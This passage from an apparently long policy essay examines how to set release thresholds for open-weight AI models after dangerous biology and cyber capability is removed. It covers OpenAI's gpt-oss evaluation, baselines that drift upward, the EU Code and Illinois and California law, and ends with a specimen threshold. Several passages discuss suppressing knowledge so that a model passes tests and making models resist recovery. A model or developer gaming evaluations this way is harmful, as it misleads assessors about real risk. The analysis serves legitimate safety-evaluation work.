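OpenAI's governance framework, published in May to explain how the company meets new laws, repeats both definitions as Tiers 2 and 3 (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Since the capability levels are the same in both, OpenAI can't have calculated them from a fixed amount of harm.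 In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, so the wording may change soon.

Anthropic distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). One of Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" concerns harmful uplift to novices. O'Brien and colleagues quote both companies' determinations from 2025. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy weapons. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months could reach its level for uplift to novices.

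OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It went further on cyberattacks in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. By September, OpenAI had more evidence. It concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so Astra became the first model it designated Critical.

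These definitions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out that the High level for biology does not specify how many novices the model must enable. The critique gives 0.01% (100 in a million) and 100% as equally possible readings. Ruling out the lower figure would take a trial with about 30,000 novices.

### Turning a trigger into a pass mark

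Neither OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical nor the 2025 statements from Anthropic and Google DeepMind set a level for a model after capability removal. According to OpenAI's framework, reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". For protection against malicious users, the framework suggests a developer could claim that these users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access.

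OpenAI can therefore still release a model that reaches High, but it must add safeguards. It prepared even Astra for release, with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. A developer can no longer monitor use or control access once it publishes the weights, so for an open-weight model, High would have to serve as a limit on the model itself.

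The burden of proof would also need to change. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may recommend no further action if a model scores below preset levels on automated tests. That is reasonable when low scores probably reflect low ability, but after unlearning, the ability may only be suppressed. A better rule would pass a model only if evaluators seriously tried to restore the capability and could still rule out a High level. OpenAI already accepts part of this reasoning, since it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability and calls for further training when testing models whose weights it will release.

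Another OpenAI rule would be unsafe for unlearned models. The company generally requires no additional safeguards when it compresses or fine-tunes a model that was below its High capability threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. But either change can restore unlearned knowledge, so the certifier would have to assume this had happened until tests on the final version showed otherwise.

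The pass mark would also have to be lower than the trigger. A model at the High threshold already significantly increases the risk of severe harm, so a model just below it is not necessarily safe. OpenAI mentions "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept residual risk, but doesn't say how large they should be. A certifier would need a specific margin and a test that could measure it meaningfully.

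### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

The closest thing to a public decision about residual capability is OpenAI's release of two open-weight models in August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content out of the training data, using filters it had built for an earlier model. The company also cut several biology datasets by about half.

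This removal had little visible effect. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. Once both models had stopped refusing, they scored about the same on biology. The researchers suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, but they also acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might increase its capability, which they did not test. Without an otherwise identical unfiltered model, nobody can tell how much capability the filter removed.

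OpenAI did not rely on the filter to make the model safe. It created private versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests and were as capable in biology or cybersecurity as its staff could make them. The table compares the biology version with human experts. Most of the tests use harmless substitutes for dangerous work.

| Test | Expert scores | Worst-case gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
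| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) and 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either subject. In biology, this conclusion seems to have depended largely on the two tests that involved finding errors in procedures, because the model beat at least one expert baseline on every other test. The expert scores also need careful reading, because the model card gives 54% as the experts' consensus score on published procedures, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same figure as the 80th percentile.

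The comparison with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, supports the conclusion. The worst-case biology version beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and did worse on OpenAI's other main biology tests. The cybersecurity version came within three points of o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. These results are good evidence that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, but weaker evidence that novices could not use it to cause harm, since no novices took part.

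OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio ran its own tests and found that the worst-case version of gpt-oss generally did better than the DeepSeek model. OpenAI added two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, to the comparison after they came out. It concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, because on most tests at least one open model came close to the worst-case version.

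Wallace and colleagues are slightly less reassuring, writing that the release may add a small amount of biological capability. Even before the additional training, gpt-oss was significantly ahead of its open rivals on the unpublished laboratory procedures. They did not retrain the rivals or give them the same tools, so the comparison understates what those models could do and probably overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was. In a release decision, it is safer to overstate the advance than to understate it.

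Comparing a new model with the best public score on each test can also miss an advantage that comes from combining skills. Suppose one public model scores 60% on planning and 40% on troubleshooting, and another scores 40% and 60%. A new model that scores 60% on both would not exceed the best public score on either test, but it would be better than each public model at a task that needed both skills. An attacker could reduce this advantage by switching between the public models, but might not remove it. OpenAI acknowledges that no single open model consistently beat the others in biology.

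Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones, and added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. It turned down three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted stronger supporting software for the model in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
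- They wanted OpenAI to drop the test on published procedures from its criteria, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a unique source of evidence and considered wider changes to the criteria out of scope.
- They wanted a measure of how far open models could fill in for closed ones on questions that the closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless substitute questions, so the result would be uninformative.

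OpenAI's answer to the request for stronger software has some support in cybersecurity, where no additional method that Wallace and colleagues tried raised scores by more than four points. Its answer on refusals is less satisfying, because the reviewers' concern remains untested if the substitute questions can't show what happens when a closed model refuses a malicious request.

The decision combined several of the pass marks. OpenAI checked that the model stayed below High after a costly attempt to raise its capability, and separately that it added little to public models. It did not require the model to score at chance level or match a filtered reference. For an open-weight model, the check on the worst-case version is much stronger evidence than a low score on the released version, which scored zero on the written questions about biological threats simply because it refused to answer.

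### When the pass marks disagree

A model can pass one of these rules and fail another. The table shows three invented models on a four-option test, with a recovery budget of $10,000. Suppose evaluators have good evidence that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60%.

| Model | Score at release | Score after $10,000 of retraining | Filtered reference | Best public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
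| A | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 65% | 68% | 40% | 70% |
| C | 26% | 64% | 40% | 70% |

Model A matches its filtered reference but exceeds every public model in dangerous capability. This could easily happen with a very large model, because filtered models can also improve with size. Removal worked as well as filtering could have, but publishing A would still give attackers capability they can't get from public models. A stays below the danger level even after retraining, so a developer might reasonably release it.

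Model B would pass the public comparison because it is no more capable than models people can already download. But those models are dangerous, and so is B, which is still far more capable than its filtered reference after removal. Model C has the best release score, near chance and below both comparison models, but anyone with $10,000 can make it dangerous.

None of these scores measures uplift, so the table can't show whether a model passes the uplift rule. That rule could also give a different result from the other rules.

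If a model had to pass all five, A would fail for scoring above chance, even with no evidence that its knowledge was dangerous. A more sensible rule would set a fixed ceiling on dangerous capability and test the model against it after a specified effort to recover what was removed. Parity would then show how well the removal method worked, and the public comparison would show what the release added.

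### When the baseline keeps moving

Comparison with public models allows capability to drift upwards without any developer breaking the rule. Suppose the best public model scores 45%, and each new release may exceed the current best by up to 3 points because evaluators treat that as a marginal difference. After n releases, the best public score can be:

45% + 3n percentage points

It reaches 60% after five releases. Some of Wallace and colleagues' results had margins several points wide, so tests like theirs might not reliably detect any of these steps. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

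The gpt-oss evaluation shows how quickly a baseline can change. Two competing models came out before OpenAI had finished the evaluation, and they made gpt-oss look like less of an advance. Including them in the baseline was reasonable, since an attacker could already download them. But their release made OpenAI's own release easier to justify, and gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer.

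Closed models can give some indication of how the baseline will change. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap held, open models would have matched ChatGPT agent by about July 2026, a year after OpenAI treated it as High in biology. From then on, a developer that compared its model only with public ones could have released the weights of a High model.

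OpenAI's definition of High avoids this drift by comparing a model with the tools of 2021, but evaluators can't easily recreate the internet of 2021 for a control group. A model can also fail this comparison even if it adds nothing to what is freely available now. Withholding such a model would not take existing models off the internet, which is the best argument for a relative baseline. However, models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to retrain or how often they invent facts, so another release may still help an attacker.

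Safeguards can drift in the same way. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its required safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These terms are more restrictive than the account in Fortune (2025), which reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Even so, if every company adopted OpenAI's rule, the least careful one could pull the others down to just above its own standard.

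A developer could limit the drift by always comparing releases with the models that were public on a particular date. In the invented series, the limit would stay at 48%, so a second release at 51% would fail even though it scored only 3 points higher than the first.

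## Should explicit thresholds be fixed in advance?

A developer that compares its releases with the models public on a fixed date has set part of its standard in advance. A full threshold would also specify the capability to be tested, the test, how much effort testers put into recovering the removed capability, and the acceptable limit, all before anyone sees a score. None of the developers' frameworks described so far includes such a threshold for a model after capability removal, and researchers disagree about how far anyone could justify one.

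### From acceptable risk to a capability limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, from capability thresholds, which limit what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. Many older industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

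Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm, and use it to estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. This level becomes the capability threshold. Developers would mostly rely on it when making release decisions, because evaluators can measure capabilities far more reliably than risks.

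An invented example shows how hard the middle step is. Suppose a regulator will accept one extra successful attack every 10,000 years because of a model, and people make ten serious attempts a year. The model may then raise the chance of success per attempt by at most 1 in 100,000. To confirm that in a trial, researchers would need about 300,000 participants, even if every one of them failed. The trial would cost $3.7 billion if each participant cost as much as in Active Site's laboratory study. The permitted increase would be ten times larger if people made one attempt a year, and ten times smaller if they made 100. A developer would therefore have to put the limit on something it can test, such as a score on laboratory problems, and choose the score partly by judgement. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and want risk thresholds to "inform, but not determine" where capability thresholds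 go.

Part of the proposal has since entered regulation. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which helps developers meet the European Union's AI Act. Developers who sign the code estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk and define risk tiers by what a model can do. They may include the risk estimates in the tiers but don't have to, which is close to the arrangement that Koessler and colleagues recommended. METR has published a template with sample wording for such tiers, including one for models that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

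### What a preset limit would change

The main argument for fixing a threshold in advance is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, as Koessler and colleagues point out. The same model can pass one standard and fail another, so a developer that tests first can then choose a standard the model meets. For example, if the model is dangerous but no more so than models people can already download, the developer will be inclined to judge it by comparison with those models.

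A shared threshold would also make research results comparable. Sondej and colleagues retrained their RepSelect models on far less text than O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models, so nobody can say which removal is harder to reverse. If both teams had reported whether their models stayed below the same score after the same recovery effort, readers could compare the two.

Fixing a threshold in advance would also give outsiders something to audit. In a press release about GRAM, AE Studio (2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that the released model "behaved as if it never learned" the dangerous information, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. GRAM did about as well as filtering, so the claim is fair if the standard is a model that never saw the data, but false if the standard is a compute ratio near zero, which neither method came close to in the experiment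 on children's stories. An auditor cannot judge the claim until someone chooses one of these standards.

Finally, a fixed threshold would give researchers a target. Removal papers mostly compete on how far a WMDP score falls, which rewards suppressing a capability rather than removing it. A limit on the score after attempts to recover the capability would reward methods whose effects last. Developers could also meet the limit however they like. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage over rules that prescribe particular safeguards, because AI is changing too fast for anyone to know which safeguards will be best in a few years.

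### Objections and replies

Once a release depends on a score, developers will try to improve that score. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies would exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the results they want. They suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, so that no single person controls the total. In capability removal, a developer can lower the score by suppressing the knowledge instead of removing it. Assessors can make this harder by using private questions and by testing the model after retraining, which tends to undo suppression. A developer could still train its model to resist the recovery methods it expects, so assessors would need to keep some of their methods secret. Developers already choose filters and settings by their scores on public tests, so the problem exists without thresholds, but a threshold would make more depend on the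 scores.

Koessler and colleagues take most seriously the objection that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There is little data on past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Even industries with long records disagree about what risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from a yearly chance of 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

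Supporters of fixed thresholds reply that a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it names one. This is a good argument against having no standard, but it doesn't justify any particular number. A limit that is too strict keeps useful models from biologists and security researchers who would do no harm with them. Still, a regulator can relax a strict limit later, but if it tightens a lenient one, the open-weight models that already passed will remain in circulation.

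Certificates may also create false confidence, especially if the law rewards them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have given civil immunity for harms caused by a model certified by a private, state-approved organisation. Developers would then have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and victims would have borne the losses from a mistaken certificate. The legislature's digest of the final law contains no such protection. Careful wording can also reduce false confidence. "Stayed below 35% after $50,000 of attempted recovery" is harder to misread than "safe", though many people will only hear that the model has a certificate.

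A detailed pass mark might help attackers by showing which knowledge most worries evaluators, and a published failure could reveal that a particular model's dangerous capability is easy to restore. The usual remedy is to publish the general capability, the budget, the limit and the result, and keep the questions and recovery methods private. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* offers a precedent by letting developers redact published documents to protect public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as safety allows, and keep the full text for five years. Their auditors see the unredacted version. Such secrecy leaves outsiders less able to check for themselves, so they must rely more on the assessor's competence and independence.

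The last objection is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If the cost of recovery halved every year, a model that withstood $50,000 of retraining today would withstand only about $1,600 worth in five years. An expiry date would force a new test, and developers who sign the EU Code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. Expiry dates work well for a model on the developer's own computers. When a certificate for an open-weight model expires, nobody can withdraw the copies, so the assessor has to allow at the outset for several years of cheaper computing and better methods. Thresholds can also become too strict over time, for example if vaccines or software defences improve.

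These replies vary in strength, and together they support a rule that a failed test should stop the release of an open-weight model, but a pass should not be enough to approve it. A developer can release a wrongly blocked model a few months later but cannot recall one that it wrongly released. That is a reason to let a failed test settle the decision, although Koessler and colleagues would not let a risk threshold settle it in either direction, because the estimates are so uncertain. The rule will delay some harmless models.

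### Anthropic's position on open-weight models

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposing such a ban. He argues partly that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biology and the model's alignment. He says that whether open models pose more risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He mentions GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

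In context, Amodei is rejecting a verdict on open-weight models as a class, though the sentence sounds like a rejection of preset thresholds. He makes the same complaint about those who assume that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He suspects that in biology it helps attackers more, because an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years. A regulator could still set a threshold for models without deciding beforehand which will pass, just as a driving examiner can fix the pass mark before anyone takes the test.

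Mandatory testing also requires decisions that Amodei leaves open. "Sufficiently capable" is itself a threshold for which models to test, and someone has to decide which results would block a release, since his statement gives no pass mark. Mandatory testing would conflict with fixing thresholds in advance only if testers decided what was acceptable after seeing a model's results. The one good reason for doing that is that early results can show that a limit is in the wrong place. Regulators could address this by choosing the limit using models that are already public and applying it only to later ones.

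Amodei also thinks that testing has to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons. A written limit would probably matter more in such cooperation, because neither government has much reason to trust the other's unexplained verdict.

### What current rules require

The EU Code has the most detailed rules on acceptable risk. Its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign must define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not proceed until they have reduced it.

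They must also leave a safety margin, which has to take account of several ways in which a test can mislead:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the evaluators may have failed to bring out all of its capability
- people may get around the safeguards or switch them off

The Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how the developer will release the model. Its list of example safeguards includes filtering training data but not unlearning. Developers must also report how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the fully elicited model, and this comparison could serve as a test of removal. But because Samwald and colleagues leave the tiers to each developer, these rules on acceptance and safeguards specify neither a residual level nor a particular test that a removal method must pass.

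CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that because developers define their tiers beforehand, they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. The Code is a little looser. A developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Depending on when those dates fall, the developer may already have seen some test results. It may also update the framework later, if it records what it changed and why, and gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. A developer could therefore still change its standard to suit a release, but the AI Office would be able to see the change.

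Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to recognise capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

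Each of these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

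The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The framework and audit provisions set no threshold for the dangerous capability that remains after unlearning and require no test of its removal, so a developer with a lenient threshold could comply fully. The developer could also relax its threshold if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

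One definition in the law would still be useful for setting a threshold for residual capability. The Illinois General Assembly excluded from catastrophic risk any information that people can find in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information is already available. If a regulator adopted the same wording for capability, developers could not justify each release by citing the previous one.

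The computing cut-off would exclude many of the models this kind of threshold is meant to cover. O'Brien and colleagues used about 2 × 10²² operations to train each of their filtered models, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of the Illinois minimum. A small model that specialised in biology could be dangerous and still fall outside the law.

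In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI assessors. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must act by January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the measures for doing so. The agency must also convene working groups on standards. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary. The trade news site CIO Dive reports that the second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency.

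As the digest and the report describe them, neither law sets a permitted level of residual capability or a test for removal. California is arranging who may assess models, but no one has yet agreed on the standard a model must meet. The working groups could recommend one, and the state would then have registered auditors who could apply it.

### A specimen threshold

The table shows what a complete threshold might look like for Alder, an invented open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. All the numbers are illustrative. Before removal, Alder scored 60% on the test.

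| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Solving practical problems in laboratory work on dangerous viruses |
| Test | 1,000 unpublished open-ended questions about harmless stand-in viruses; experts mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them |
| Elicitation and recovery budget | Two separate teams try to raise the score by prompting and retraining; each has eight weeks, $50,000 of computing and 20,000 published papers |
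| Limit | A true score below 35% for every version tested |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided, with one attempt |
| Allowed modifications | Compression to 8 or 4 bits, and any further training within the recovery budget |
| Assessor | An organisation with full access to the weights and no financial interest in the developer; the regulator chooses it before testing |
| Expiry | 12 months after release, or earlier if someone publishes a much cheaper recovery method |

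The 35% limit assumes that evaluators have evidence that novices get serious help at about 45% and above. The regulator subtracted ten points because attackers may do better than the two teams. In practice, the 45% would be the hardest entry to defend, for the reasons that Koessler and colleagues give. The recovery budget is generous compared with those in published research, since it would cover about 1,000 of the longest retraining runs that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models.

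The "allowed modifications" entry lists the changes under which the certificate still holds, so the assessor must test the compressed versions as well as the original, and the highest score counts. The entry does not forbid other changes, since nobody can stop the owner of a copy from making them.

Suppose the developer submits two versions of Alder, one trained on filtered data and the other unlearned after training.

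| Version | Score at release | Highest score after recovery | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 24% | 31% | 33.4% | Pass |
| Unlearned | 12% | 34% | 36.5% | Fail |

The teams recovered much more from the unlearned version than from the filtered version, even though the unlearned version looked better at release, having lost 80% of its original score compared with 60%. The unlearned version's highest score, 34%, is below the 35% limit, but it fails because a model with a true score above 35% could easily have scored 34% on a test of 1,000 questions. With about 6,100 questions, a score of 34% would have passed. The developer could have asked for a longer test, but only before seeing the result.

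The filtered version's pass is not very secure either, because the calculation treats the 1,000 questions as independent. If many of them depended on the same few techniques and this doubled the standard error, the upper bound would rise to 35.8% and the filtered version would fail too. The threshold would therefore also have to specify how to group related questions.

The specimen limits only what Alder can do from its own knowledge, because the teams may retrain it on papers but not give it papers during the test. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used dangerous information well when it was in the prompt, and Alder might do the same. A regulator worried about people who already have the right papers would also need a limit on how much better those people do with Alder than with the papers alone.
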